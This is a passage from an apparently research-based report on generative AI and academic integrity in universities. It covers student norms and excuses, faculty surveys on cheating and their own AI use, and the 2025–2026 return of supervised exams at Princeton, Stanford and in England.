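Other reactions go beyond the old norm, which never condemned help that the instructor allowed. One student associated AI with cheating although none of his teachers had explicitly banned it. Another described a class that shamed its teacher for using AI to come up with ideas, although a teacher isn't being assessed. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), an earlier interview study, describes a seminar where students were allowed to use AI but avoided it because they feared others would look down on them or think they were cheating.

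Some students seem to be extending the ideal of independent work into a new norm against being seen using AI. This norm is a poor substitute for the old one, because it discourages students from openly asking a chatbot for an explanation but does little to stop them from having it write an essay at home. The interviews can't show how common the new norm is, and there are no comparable interviews from before ChatGPT.

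Shame about using AI may also fade as its use becomes more visible. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked UK residents to imagine being new employees who sought help with a report, either from an AI tool or from a senior analyst, and whose client then disliked the result. Participants reported more regret when they had used AI, but the difference was smaller if their colleagues or manager usually used it too. Using AI broke no rule in this imagined workplace, so shame about cheating may last longer. Imas expects the shame to pass once courses settle where AI belongs, as happened with calculators.

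### Pressure to keep up with classmates

Students who think that everyone else uses AI may feel that honest work puts them at a disadvantage. In the 2026 survey, 39.9% of Dartmouth undergraduates said they had to use AI on out-of-class assignments because so many of their peers did. If these students overestimate how many of their peers have AI write their essays, some of this pressure comes from a false belief.

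de Souza Santos, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education*, asked 116 software engineering students in several countries about times they had used AI in ways they believed were against the rules or expectations of a course. One thought that at least 80% of the class was using it, "so if I don't, then I am the dumb one". This student is in the position of the honest player in the prisoner's dilemma whose classmate uses the chatbot.

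However, only 30% of the students said peer norms had made this use easier or more tempting, the lowest share for any of the six listed factors. Far more chose heavy workloads or overlapping deadlines (78%) and remote or online assignments (60%). This seems to conflict with McCabe and Trevino's finding that students' beliefs about their peers were the strongest predictor of cheating. But people may not notice how much others influence them, and a deadline is easier to remember than a gradual change in what seems normal. The survey also had no comparison group of students who had followed the rules, so it can't show which of these factors led to misuse.

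### Excuses that leave the rule standing

Students can break a rule they still accept if they have an excuse for the occasion. In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young offenders often share society's view of right and wrong but use "techniques of neutralization" to set it aside. They described five, and students give reasons for using AI that resemble most of them:

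| Technique | The excuse | A similar reason from students | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Circumstances forced me | "I have no other choice but to use this" | Hamilton and colleagues |
| Denial of injury | It did no harm | Undisclosed paraphrasing is just efficient, harmless support | Dagtekin and Erkalkan |
| Denial of the victim | The person wronged deserved it | "the teacher isn't checking anything anyway" | de Souza Santos and colleagues |
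| Condemnation of the condemners | The people who judge me are no better | No clear example, though a student could point to a teacher's own AI use | |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | I did it for others | A group was desperate to fix its project in the week it was due | de Souza Santos and colleagues |

Some of these matches are loose. The student who said the teacher wasn't checking may have meant only that the risk was low. The 34% of software engineering students who mentioned unclear rules weren't necessarily making excuses either, because a student who didn't know a use was forbidden had nothing to neutralize.

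Later researchers added "everyone does it" to the original five. Unlike a student who believes this, one who blames a deadline still accepts that students should do their own work, and may do so again when the deadline has passed. Bicchieri's conditional followers follow a norm only if they believe others do, so one who believes that everyone cheats has no reason to return to honest work until that belief changes.

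Students' feelings afterward don't show whether they had stopped believing in the rule or still believed in it but excused themselves for breaking it. Of the 116 software engineering students, 36% said they felt indifferent and 21% said they felt guilty. The indifferent students may never have cared about the rule, or they may have had an excuse that kept them from feeling guilty. Students may also have thought of their reasons only afterward, whereas Sykes and Matza held that such excuses come before the act and make it possible.

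### Whether publishing the true figures would help

Universities have tried to correct students' beliefs about each other before, in campaigns against heavy drinking. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarizes the classic study of such mistaken beliefs, by Prentice and Miller (1993). In it, 132 Princeton undergraduates tended to rate themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than they rated the average student. Another 94 students were asked about a ban on beer kegs, and those who misjudged the majority's view were less inclined to act on their own opinion and felt more alienated.

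Many colleges responded to such findings by publicizing figures showing that most students drank moderately. Some public health officials say fewer students then reported drinking heavily, according to the Hechinger Report. That alone is weak evidence that the campaigns worked, since drinking may have been declining anyway and students may have become less willing to admit to heavy drinking. Randomized trials are a better test. A 2015 Cochrane review of trials among university students, led by David Foxcroft, found that telling students about their peers' drinking had effects too small to matter in practice.

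No one appears to have published a trial of such a campaign for students' use of AI. Like the drinking campaigns, it would have to rely on what students say about themselves for the "true" figure. If Dartmouth announced that only 17% of its students frequently drafted essays with AI, students who believed the figure was 63% might conclude that their classmates had lied. A campaign could also backfire if it told students that 83% of their classmates use AI without saying for what, because this might persuade the rest to start.

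Figures on what students approve of might be safer. In the UK survey of December 2025, 85% of students did not select unedited AI text as acceptable in assessed work. A university that found similar views among its own students could tell some of them, then compare that group's beliefs and conduct with those of students who had not yet heard the figure.

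## What academic staff think, and how they use AI themselves

Academic staff also have to guess how much students cheat, and most of those surveyed think cheating has increased. For *The AI Challenge* (2026), Elon University and the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) surveyed 1,057 US faculty between October 29 and November 26, 2025. Asked "Has cheating increased on your campus since Generative AI tools have become widely available?", 57% said it had increased a lot, 21% said a little, 5% said it had not changed, and 18% didn't know. Respondents had no option to say that cheating had fallen.

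The two organizations invited people from their own list, and they warn that the results do not represent all US faculty. Their note on methods gives no response rate, which matters because staff who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Response rates in other surveys vary widely. The Citadel (2025), a military college in South Carolina, received answers from 190 of its 339 faculty, or 56%, when it asked about AI misuse in spring 2025. Potasznik and Haehn (2026), in *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning*, invited 492 professors at the University of Massachusetts Boston, and only 18, or about 4%, completed the survey.

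Time for Class, a recurring survey by Tyton Partners, had a similar result. Hadley Dorn, one of its authors, told Every Learner Everywhere that faculty's perception of student cheating in 2026 was "higher than it's ever been in the history of this survey". The survey covered 1,500 instructors and more than 300 administrators, according to *Five Findings from the 2026 Time for Class Report That Surprised Us* (2026) by D2L, an education technology company that collaborated on the survey.

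### Acting on a suspicion

In the survey by Elon University and AAC&U, 33% of faculty said they had dealt with "a lot" of academic integrity cases involving AI in their own courses, and another 40% said they had dealt with a few. The survey question did not define a case, so we can't tell how many of these teachers reported a student. In a longer report on the same survey, Watson and Rainie (2026) quote one teacher who gives a zero and has the student redo the work, and another who explains the problems before allowing a second attempt. A third teacher said the administration would not pursue AI cases because nobody could prove them.

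Many staff came across misconduct before ChatGPT too. In a 2006 study by Pickard, 72% of faculty at a UK institution had encountered plagiarism in the previous academic year. In a 2019 survey by Harper and colleagues, about 68% of more than 1,000 Australian faculty had suspected at some point that someone else had written a student's assignment. The 73% who had dealt with AI cases in 2025 is therefore not unusually high, although it covers only misconduct involving AI.

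ICAI offers universities a survey that asks faculty what misconduct they perceive and what they have done about it. It sends each participating university a report on its own results.

### Why staff estimates are not measurements

Staff rarely see students do their coursework, so surveys of staff show what they believe students do. *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (Angehr, Bloem and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,482 US faculty, conducted between June and August 2025 for the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test. When asked how they believed their students used AI, 74% chose writing essays or papers, and 46% thought that at least half of their students did this.

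It's easy to report such beliefs as facts by accident. A third of faculty believe that their students use AI to get feedback on drafts, but Angehr and colleagues write at one point that a third of college students do so.

Staff beliefs about how students use AI also depend on what staff assign. At least 88% of faculty in English, history, the humanities and the social sciences thought their students used AI to write essays or papers, compared with fewer than half in mathematics. Students report much less use of this kind. At Dartmouth, only 17% said they frequently drafted essays with AI. Some of the gap may arise because students hide their use, and some because "writing essays or papers" is a broad phrase that could include asking a chatbot for help with one paragraph.

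Mark Shanahan, who teaches politics at the University of Surrey, describes a similar gap in Times Higher Education's *Have chatbots killed the student essay?* (2025). Early in the academic year, his department pulled about 40 of roughly 900 pieces of work (about 4%) for misconduct, mostly because of AI. By the final assignments, he thought more than half of his foundation-year students had used AI, and that in many cases it had done the writing as well. The two figures describe different groups of students, and some of the AI use may have been legitimate, so the true rate of AI cheating in his courses could be well above 4% and still well below half.

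Staff can also think cheating has increased when only their suspicion has. Suppose 12 of 100 students submit essays containing forbidden AI text. A lecturer who recognizes 8 of them and wrongly suspects 18 of the other 88 will think that 26 students cheated, more than twice the true number. If the lecturer suspected only 10 students a few years earlier, when the true number was also 12, cheating will seem to have risen sharply. A lecturer who misses most AI text will instead underestimate cheating.

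The University of Colorado Boulder's *Academic Integrity in the Context of AI* argues that instructors overestimate how much text is AI-generated, and that closer scrutiny can make misconduct seem more common even when the actual rate hasn't changed. It cites several studies in which the overall rate of misconduct stayed the same. A steady rate is hard to establish because the evidence from surveys, records and grades conflicts, but the argument about perception doesn't depend on it.

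Many staff are probably too confident in their ability to recognize AI content. In the survey by Elon University and AAC&U, 66% said they were very or somewhat effective at it, but only 46% said this of their colleagues. The respondents might be better than their colleagues, since they weren't a random sample, but overconfidence is a simpler explanation. A lecturer who never reports a suspicion may never find out whether it was right. Scurr and Mangahis, who work on academic integrity at Conestoga College in Canada, recommend that institutions share the outcomes of serious cases where possible.

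### Which student uses staff consider legitimate

Elon University and AAC&U also asked faculty to judge five ways in which a student might use AI. If *l*, *c* and *u* are the shares who answered "legitimate", "cheating" and "not sure", the chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer is

chance of agreement = *l*² + *c*² + *u*²

It would be 33% if the answers were evenly split and 100% if everyone agreed.

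| What the student does | Legitimate | Cheating | Not sure | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI to brainstorm and refine project ideas | 64% | 22% | 14% | 48% |
| Uses AI to improve the work, for example by checking facts or adjusting the structure | 60% | 23% | 16% | 44% |
| Gives AI a draft and the grading rubric, asks how to get an A and makes the edits | 45% | 34% | 21% | 36% |
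| Writes a paper from a detailed AI outline | 29% | 52% | 18% | 39% |
| Has AI write the first draft, then edits it | 11% | 76% | 13% | 61% |

The AI-written draft was the only case where a clear majority of pairs of teachers gave the same answer. Two of these teachers asked about using AI feedback to get an A would agree only slightly more than a third of the time.

Some of this disagreement may reflect differences between courses rather than values. The scenarios did not mention what the instructor allowed, so respondents may have applied their own rules. Most respondents (87%) had written guidelines on AI for their students, but only 35% said that their department had written any.

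Teachers' views also vary by subject. In the College Board survey, 66% of English faculty had a negative view of AI in higher education, compared with 25% in business and communications. One business professor, who wrote, "What I once called cheating I now call intelligent learning," had replaced research papers with assignments that encourage students to use AI.

Staff also disagreed about academic integrity before AI. *Measuring Attitudes Towards Academic Integrity in Irish Higher Education*, by Gibson, Lima and colleagues, describes a review of Australasian research from 1990 to 2020 that noted inconsistencies in how staff understood academic integrity and responded to breaches. Without an older survey that used comparable scenarios, we can't tell whether staff disagree more now.

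### Where staff and students agree

US faculty accept AI help with ideas more readily than with wording, as do the UK students in HEPI's December 2025 survey. Using AI for research ideas was acceptable to 46% of students and 64% of faculty, structuring thoughts with it to 43% and 29%, and using edited AI text to 23% and 11%. The faculty figures are for the closest uses to those in the student survey.

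Students were about twice as likely as staff to accept edited AI text. The real gap may be wider, because students ticked acceptable uses on a list and may have skipped some they didn't object to, whereas staff had to judge each use. This could also explain why staff seemed more tolerant of brainstorming. The comparison is rough because the two groups were in different countries, and because following a detailed outline involves more AI help than structuring one's thoughts.

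The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), a much larger survey, asked 18,114 faculty and 27,284 students in 35 countries about learning rather than particular acts. Many questions went to only some of them. It found that 73% of faculty agreed that students use AI at the expense of developing their own skills, and 66% of students worried that AI could make learning too shallow. In the US and Canada, the figures were 80% for faculty and 81% for students.

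Students in the US and Canada may be less hostile to AI than some accounts suggest. Asked whether they would be disappointed if AI were prohibited, 55% disagreed. University of Kansas Center for Teaching Excellence's *Worldwide, faculty express optimism about AI; in the U.S., not so much* reports this as 55% supporting a ban at their institution. Some of these students may want a ban, but others may just not mind one.

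Faculty and students seem furthest apart on whether the rules are clear. Although 87% of the US faculty surveyed had written guidelines, the Digital Education Council found that 57% of students worldwide lacked clear guidance on AI in their assessments. Both could be true at the same university, because a general statement in a syllabus may not tell students what they can do in a particular assignment. Faculty have a similar complaint, as only 37% of those asked agreed that their institution's AI guidelines were practical and easy to apply.

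### Staff use of AI in teaching

The Digital Education Council found that 77% of faculty used AI in their teaching in 2026, up from 61% in its previous survey. *What Faculty Want* (2025) reports that the earlier survey was much smaller, with 1,681 faculty. The rise was 16 points in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 11 in the Asia-Pacific region, 7 in Latin America and only 3 in the US and Canada. Because three of the four regions rose by less than 16 points, part of the 16-point worldwide rise must come from a change in where the respondents worked.

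Faculty in the US and Canada are also unusually wary of AI. Only 54% used it in their teaching in 2026, and 55% considered it a serious risk to human intellectual development, compared with 35% worldwide, so the American surveys are a poor guide to staff opinion elsewhere.

Most American faculty who use AI use it for only a few tasks. In the College Board survey, 77% had used it in their work, but that includes the 33% who had used software to detect plagiarism or other dishonesty. The most common use was creating or revising teaching materials, at 38%. Only 13% had used AI to give students feedback, and 12% to grade or assess students' work.

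Elon University and AAC&U asked faculty to judge uses of AI by both faculty and students. The table's last column gives the most similar use that the same respondents reported.

| What the faculty member does | Legitimate | Cheating | Not sure | Closest reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has AI draft a syllabus, then edits it | 50% | 30% | 20% | Developing a syllabus: 34% |
| Has AI create slides for class | 46% | 32% | 22% | Preparing lectures and presentations: 43% |
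| Uses AI to answer students' emails | 26% | 52% | 21% | Communicating with students: 19% |
| Uses AI to grade essays | 10% | 71% | 19% | Grading student work: 11% |
| Has AI write portions of a journal article | 7% | 82% | 11% | Writing research papers: 28% |

It's odd to call an AI-drafted syllabus "cheating", since few teachers have promised that they wrote every word. The 30% who chose that word may have meant only that they disapproved. Gibson and colleagues note that many academic integrity researchers now prefer "misconduct" to "dishonesty", partly to avoid assuming bad intent.

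Staff's use of AI in teaching broadly matches what they consider acceptable. About as many graded with AI as thought it legitimate to grade essays with it. The College Board's figure of 12% is similar, which makes it more believable that AI grading was uncommon in the US in 2025. However, staff may underreport it for the same reasons that students underreport cheating.

Staff also seem to misjudge each other, but in the opposite direction to students. In the survey by Elon University and AAC&U, 74% of respondents used AI at least occasionally, but the average guess was that only about 44% of faculty at their institution used it for work (based on the midpoints of the answer ranges). Some of the 74% may use AI only outside work, which would explain part of the difference. But if staff do underestimate their colleagues' use, they may be reluctant to mention their own.

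### Whether students see a double standard

A student who can't use AI to write an essay may think it unfair that an instructor can use it to grade one. The instructor could reply that only the student is being assessed. That justifies AI-generated slides well, because students mainly need slides to be accurate and clear. It justifies AI grading less well, because a grade is supposed to reflect an expert's judgment of the work, and a student may reasonably expect that expert to have read it.

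Staff said they were much more willing to accept AI for preparing a course than for judging students' work, so most of them would share a student's objection to AI grading.

There is little evidence on how students react to staff using AI. The surveys by Elon University and the College Board covered only staff. A student told Hamilton and colleagues about a class that shamed its teacher for using AI to find ideas, but this is a single anecdote. The Digital Education Council found that only 29% of students, and 17% in the US and Canada, thought their instructors were well equipped to guide them on AI. This reflects doubts about instructors' knowledge, not their fairness.

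A perceived double standard could still give students another excuse for breaking a rule they accept. They could argue that a teacher who won't read an essay has no right to complain about who wrote it. Teachers can become resentful too. In the College Board survey, a psychology lecturer with classes of hundreds said that AI had made giving feedback on writing feel like a waste of time. If students and teachers each think the other has stopped making an effort, both have less reason to keep making one.

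Researchers could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of a class that AI will help grade their essays. They could then ask all the students how wrong it would be to submit an AI-written essay, and compare the two halves' answers.

### AI in research papers and peer reviews

More faculty use AI in their own research than in grading. In the survey by Elon University and AAC&U, 39% had used AI to help conduct research, 30% to draft materials such as grant proposals, and 28% while writing research papers. The College Board's figures from a few months earlier are lower, at 29% for research or scholarship and 18% for academic writing.

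Another 19% had used AI for "other scholarly-related work, such as writing peer reviews". The share who had used it for peer reviews may be smaller, since this category includes other tasks. Unlike researchers who use AI on their own papers, reviewers who use it may be giving a company someone else's unpublished work.

Among respondents, 28% had used AI while writing papers, and 82% considered it cheating to have AI write portions of an article. These figures add up to 110%, so at least about 10% of respondents must belong to both groups. They are not necessarily hypocritical, since they may have used AI only to correct grammar or shorten an abstract. Only 6% of all respondents used it "a lot" when writing papers.

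Elon University and AAC&U did not ask respondents whether they had disclosed this use. They also did not specify whether the imagined article's author had disclosed the AI's contribution. Most publishers allow AI-generated text if authors disclose it, so the 82% either held a stricter view than the journals or assumed that the author had not disclosed it. Authors who want to follow the rules may also struggle to find out what they are. According to ICAI's newsletter, a 2026 review by Wahyuni and colleagues of publications on AI-assisted academic writing drew attention to inconsistent guidelines.

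Academics' suspicions of AI use in published papers can be as weakly supported as suspicions about students' essays. Potasznik and Haehn think that AI wrote parts of some articles that recommend a "balanced" approach to AI in education. Their evidence includes that phrase, which they consider typical of ChatGPT, and one paper's 12 uses of the word "foster". They may be right, but a misconduct panel would need better evidence to punish a student.

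Most academics still say they believe in the norm they enforce on students, although their own use of AI in writing is some evidence that they are abandoning it. Slightly more of them condemned AI-written portions of a journal article (82%) than a student's edited AI draft (76%). If they are breaking the norm, they resemble the many students who cheated before ChatGPT while saying they believed cheating was wrong.

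The other reading is that research and coursework need different rules, because only coursework has to show what its author can do. On this view, a researcher who checks and discloses an AI-written paragraph has done nothing wrong.

This is a good argument for different rules, but most of the surveyed faculty don't seem to think this way, or they would have judged the article more leniently than the student's draft. They may be strict because universities hire and promote researchers based partly on their publications, so a paper, like an essay, is also evidence of what its author can do.

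## The return of supervised exams, 2025 to 2026

Universities that doubt whether unsupervised work shows what students can do may decide to supervise it. Princeton and Stanford had long relied on students to police each other during exams, and both changed their rules in spring 2026. That November, England's higher education regulator urged universities to use more supervised assessment.

### Princeton's new rule

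In an 1893 bargain with students, Princeton's faculty agreed to stay out of the exam room. But Jarrett and Gordin point out that the constitution of the student-run Honor Committee has no rule on supervision. The ban on proctors was in the faculty's own rules, and the faculty could end it by rewriting one line.

Two committees backed the change unanimously in April 2026. The full faculty approved it on May 11, and it took effect on July 1. Students still sign the pledge, and the Honor Committee still hears the cases. A proctor watches the exam without interfering and reports anything suspicious to the Honor Committee. According to AACRAO, proctors must sign these reports and be available as witnesses.

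The new rule covers only exams taken in class. Students still complete papers, problem sets and take-home exams unsupervised, and a different committee handles suspected cheating on them. But Gordin wrote that instructors had converted a significant proportion of take-home exams to in-class ones since the pandemic, especially since late 2022, and that this had raised tensions among students and between students and faculty.

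Students were divided on proctoring. Bonette reports that Isaac Bernstein, who chaired the student government's academics committee, surveyed 806 students that spring and found 50.1% in favor and 44.9% opposed. The deans' memo says that a majority favored proctoring or were indifferent, which is accurate but omits how close the result was. Even in a random sample of this size, chance could easily produce a five-point lead. Opponents said that students should behave honorably and that the 1893 bargain required students and faculty to trust each other.

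### Why students rarely report each other

Princeton's student newspaper, The Daily Princetonian, surveyed 501 graduating seniors in 2025. According to WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*, 44.6% knew of honor code violations and chose not to report them, while 0.4%, or about two students, had reported one. AACRAO reports that 30% of the seniors admitted cheating at least once, the same share as in Harvard's class of 2025. About 28% had used ChatGPT on an assignment that prohibited it, more than double the share in 2024.

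These figures are weak evidence of cheating in exams, because the ChatGPT question was about assignments and the 30% could include any kind of cheating. They also can't show that students have become less willing to report cheating, since there is no older Princeton figure for comparison.

According to the deans' memo, students who do report cheating now often do so anonymously, which makes it hard for the university to follow up.

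The memo's two explanations, small devices that hide cheating and fear of exposure online, describe problems that make each other worse. Suppose *n* students sit close enough to notice a classmate cheating. Each has a chance *s* of noticing, and anyone who notices has a chance *r* of reporting it. If they act independently, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *sr*)ⁿ

The table applies this to four neighbors.

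| Situation | Chance of noticing (*s*) | Chance of reporting (*r*) | At least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see, many willing to report | 50% | 30% | 48% |
| Hard to see, many willing to report | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| Easy to see, few willing to report | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| Hard to see, few willing to report | 20% | 1% | 0.8% |

The chances of noticing are invented. The 30% is the share of students at honor code colleges who told McCabe in 1999 that they would report someone for cheating on a major test. The 1% is roughly the share of Princeton seniors aware of a violation who reported one. That figure is only a loose guide, because a senior may have known of several violations, some of them outside exams.

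In this example, students' unwillingness to report cheating lowers the chance of catching it far more than the small devices do. The example also suggests that a proctor doesn't have to be very observant to make a difference. One who noticed only a fifth of the cheating, but always reported it, would raise the last figure in the table from 0.8% to about 21%.

Princeton doesn't appear to have published any results from its first supervised term, in fall 2026. In a comment below Bonette's article, David Siebert, a 1981 graduate, predicted that overall grades would drop. A drop would be useful evidence of earlier cheating, but replacing take-home exams with in-class ones could lower grades even if nobody had been cheating.

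### Stanford's pilot

According to AACRAO, Stanford faculty introduced proctoring for some in-person exams earlier, in 2023, when students largely opposed it. The students worried that it would make the campus more hostile and distrustful, and that proctors' unconscious biases might lead them to watch Black and brown students too closely.

A working group of staff and students then oversaw a pilot that began in 2024. Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026) reports that the senate voted unanimously on April 23, 2026, to permit proctoring. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, a chemistry lecturer who co-chaired the group, said the old system put an "unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to choose between cheating to keep up and reporting their peers. This argument is broader than Princeton's because it would apply even without AI.

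Instructors in the pilot said proctoring helped them assess learning, made the standards clearer and reduced students' frustration. The undergraduate and graduate student governments both approved the policy. Patricia Burchat, a physicist, said students now arrived at exams expecting a proctor. The university's account doesn't cover how much students cheated with and without proctors, so the pilot is better evidence that students came to accept supervision than that supervision reduced cheating.

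Instructors at Stanford have been allowed to proctor any in-person exam since September 1, 2026, but they don't have to. *Updates to Stanford’s Policy on Proctoring* (Stanford University, 2026) describes a new bylaw recommending that departments take the same approach in every section of a course. This is fairer to students, but it rules out the simplest test of whether proctoring works, comparing supervised and unsupervised sections of the same course.

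Not every college with an honor code has followed. AACRAO reports that Middlebury College's economics department decided in 2014 to proctor its exams, but that a proposal to allow proctoring college-wide failed in December 2025. A recent graduate of Haverford College in Pennsylvania told WHYY that he "never really had exams" and did final projects in his own time, so proctoring would do little for a degree like his.

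### The regulator in England

In England, the debate is mainly about coursework and unsupervised online exams. The regulator, the Office for Students, studied the problem with Advance HE, which works to improve university teaching. They spoke to more than 300 students and staff between June and September 2026.

The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (November 11, 2026) found that students could often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge being tested. Universities usually could not tell for certain whether a student had followed their AI policy. The report concluded that "secure" assessments, designed to prevent students from using AI, would often be the most effective.

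*OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* (McVitty, 2026) reports that the evidence comes from round tables, workshops and interviews, and that only 91 participants were students or student representatives. The evidence therefore shows what people in universities worry about, but it can't show how common cheating is. Students often said that some peers completed assessments with AI, sometimes in minutes, and got similar grades to those who did the work themselves.

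That detail comes from 凤凰网's *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article. It also reports that the regulator threatened to fine universities that fail to stop students misusing AI. Josh Fleming, the regulator's director of strategy, called AI a "generational risk" to the system. He said detectors were too unreliable for disciplinary use and that universities would do better to design assessments in which cheating isn't possible.

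Fleming sounded milder in *Making AI work for students*, a blog post published the same day, which said that universities were best placed to decide how to respond and that "heavy-handed intervention could constrain innovation" (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026). The two positions are compatible if the regulator intends to fine only universities that make little effort, but a university can't easily tell from the two statements how much effort is enough.

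McVitty, who edits the higher education website Wonkhe, agrees that universities are responsible for their standards. But she writes that most have little money to invest and no established plan to follow as they work out how to respond. She says they need advice on how to change their assessments more than reminders that they must.

The Guardian summarized the regulator's advice as a return to traditional exams. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, objects that the regulator's report used the word "traditional" only once, to describe the University of Melbourne's list of secure assessments. The regulator also counts presentations, performances and practical tests as ways to keep AI out, and it welcomes tasks in which students use AI responsibly, if those tasks still measure what the students know.

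The representative body Universities UK replied that many universities had already introduced more in-person exams, presentations and vivas, and that different subjects need different methods. It's unclear how many have done so. The House of Lords Library briefing *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (October 2026) says only that some universities are "reportedly" moving to methods such as handwritten and oral exams.

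### Online exams that nobody watches

Philip Newton, who ran the UK list experiment on AI cheating, had already called for a faster change in an August 2026 report for the think tank Policy Exchange. Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026) describes its findings. In 2024, 78% of the universities Newton asked were using remote online exams that counted toward students' grades. Only 10% of universities supervised all such exams online, about a third of the policies for these exams did not mention generative AI, and 70% of universities planned to keep using unsupervised ones.

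The 78% matches an earlier result by Newton and Michael Draper, a colleague at Swansea University. They used freedom of information requests in *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations* to find out which universities still relied on these exams. Times Higher Education's *Most universities still use online exams despite cheating fears* reports that 93 of the 119 universities that replied still did.

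These figures count universities, so a university that set one online exam counts as much as one that set hundreds. The Policy Exchange report also says 55% of students had taken a remote online exam and more than 90% had written a take-home essay for assessment, which is better evidence that unsupervised work is common. But the information requests were two years old when the report came out, and some universities may have changed their exams since then.

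According to the report, honest students are "punished by lower grades" when others cheat in these exams. The Texas study of grades supports part of this, since A grades rose most where take-home work counted heavily. However, some of the AI use there was allowed.

A weaker argument in the report is that employers now have to test graduates themselves. Its example is a national exam for solicitors that replaced university law exams in 2021. This was before ChatGPT existed, and the solicitors' regulator said at the time that it wanted a consistent standard.

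The e-Assessment Association's *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment* agrees that unsupervised exams are vulnerable but says universities should secure them instead of abandoning them. It recommends identity checks, online supervision and software that controls what students can open, and says the technology already exists. The association's members include technology providers, which could profit from this advice.

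Holly Tatum, a psychologist at Randolph College in Virginia, is less confident in online supervision. She told Inside Higher Ed, in the article that AACRAO reproduces, that students get around it by looking at a second computer or a television screen in the room. If she is right, a camera makes a remote exam more secure, but not as secure as an exam in a hall.

### Two-track assessment

Some universities have stopped trying to enforce limits on AI in unsupervised work. Under two-track assessment, staff either supervise an assessment and keep AI out or design it assuming students will use AI. Fleming and Harrison-Graves praise the University of Bath's version, called a "two lane model". The University of Sydney similarly divides assessments into "secure" and "open".

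The first two rows of this table describe the tracks, and the other two spell out what the division implies.

| | Supervised track | Open track |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Exams, presentations, performances, practical tests | Essays or projects designed for students who use AI |
| Use of AI | Prevented | Assumed |
| What students claim by handing in the work | They can do this without AI | They take responsibility for what it contains |
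| What could still be misconduct | Consulting a hidden phone | Paying someone to do the work, or inventing data |

The old rule that all submitted work must be the student's own then applies in full only to supervised work. A student who submits a chatbot's paragraphs in the open track breaks no rule against using AI, so the university must rely on the supervised track for evidence of what the student can do alone.

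If students could use chatbots in all unsupervised work, the middle levels of the AI Assessment Scale, which are hard to enforce, would no longer apply to that work. Second-language writers would not have to worry about whether a translated sentence counts as new content, and students would not have to guess whether their classmates were breaking a rule by using a chatbot.

Students may still feel pressure to use AI. Some in Fleming and Harrison-Graves's study said they felt they had to use it to save time or get a good grade, even when they doubted that it helped them learn. In the open track, a student who prefers to write alone would compete with classmates free to use a chatbot. Either choice would be honest, but the student who writes alone could get lower marks.

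How a course combines the tracks also matters. A student might score 25% in a supervised exam and 70% on an open essay that AI mostly wrote. If each counts for half, the overall mark is 47.5%, above the 40% that UK undergraduates usually need to pass. If the exam counts for four-fifths, the mark is 34% and the student fails. A course could also require students to pass the supervised part separately.

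An open assessment can be poor even if nobody cheats. Phillip Dawson, who studies assessment at Deakin University in Australia, argues that "validity matters more than cheating", meaning that an assessment must above all measure what it is supposed to (Times Higher Education's *AI*). Fleming and Harrison-Graves similarly say that tasks that permit AI need careful review. They write that Bath's model has made its assessments more resilient, but they give no figures on cheating, grades or learning.

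### What supervised exams can measure

Kelly Coate, the provost of Richmond American University London, said that pushing a return to in-person assessment would be the "worst thing" universities could do in response to AI. She considers such exams a poor test of students' skills (Times Higher Education, *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’*, 2026). The e-Assessment Association similarly warns that exams in an exam hall can test memory more than understanding.

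A serious objection to closed-book exams is that they can't test whether a student can find sources in an archive or revise a long argument over several weeks. But an unsupervised essay tests these skills only if the student uses them, and a marker often can't tell whether they did. Unless universities can supervise other kinds of work, they have to choose between good evidence about a narrow set of skills and doubtful evidence about a wider one.

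A student can defend a long project in a viva, or analyze unfamiliar sources in a supervised room with books available. Peter Turchi, a Princeton graduate who later taught aerospace engineering, commented on Bonette's article that he used to let large classes bring books and notes, so that students gained nothing from memorizing formulas or looking them up in secret. Open books would not stop a student from asking a chatbot to solve the problem, so the exam would still need supervision.

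Controlled exams may also suit some students better than others. Future Campus' *Protecting Integrity but Losing Learning?* asks whether more uniform assessment could undo years of progress on inclusion. A student who writes slowly in English, for example, is at a greater disadvantage in a timed exam than in an essay with a three-week deadline. The Office for Students says secure assessments must also be accessible, but that takes staff and space. At Stanford, faculty asked how they would find large enough rooms and accommodate disabled students. Poehlmann said the university needed to expand its central testing center for disabled students more quickly, and called the whole task "a huge ask on faculty".

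### Phones, smart glasses and large halls

Supervision doesn't stop all cheating, and the deans at Princeton did not expect it to. Tricia Bertram Gallant, who directs the academic integrity office at the University of California, San Diego, told Inside Higher Ed that proctoring was a "medium-security" measure. In a class of 30, staff can check identity cards and watch for phones and Meta's smart glasses, which look much like ordinary ones. With 600 students and ten minutes between classes, she said, even checking identity cards is very difficult.

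Smart glasses weaken the case for relying on proctors to catch cheating, and the case for relying on classmates even more. A student concentrating on an exam is unlikely to inspect a neighbor's glasses, whereas a proctor can check them at the door. Still, a university that supervises an exam badly may trust the results more than it should. Bertram Gallant's account gives no figures on how often students cheat with smart glasses, so it is hard to say how urgent the problem is.

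### Supervision and trust

Several Princeton alumni objected to supervision in comments below Bonette's article. James Wright, class of 1958, recalled feeling a small surge of pride whenever he signed the pledge, and thought that abandoning its central role would reduce trust. Randy Evans, class of 1969, wrote that proctoring implied that Princeton expected its students to cheat and lie about it.

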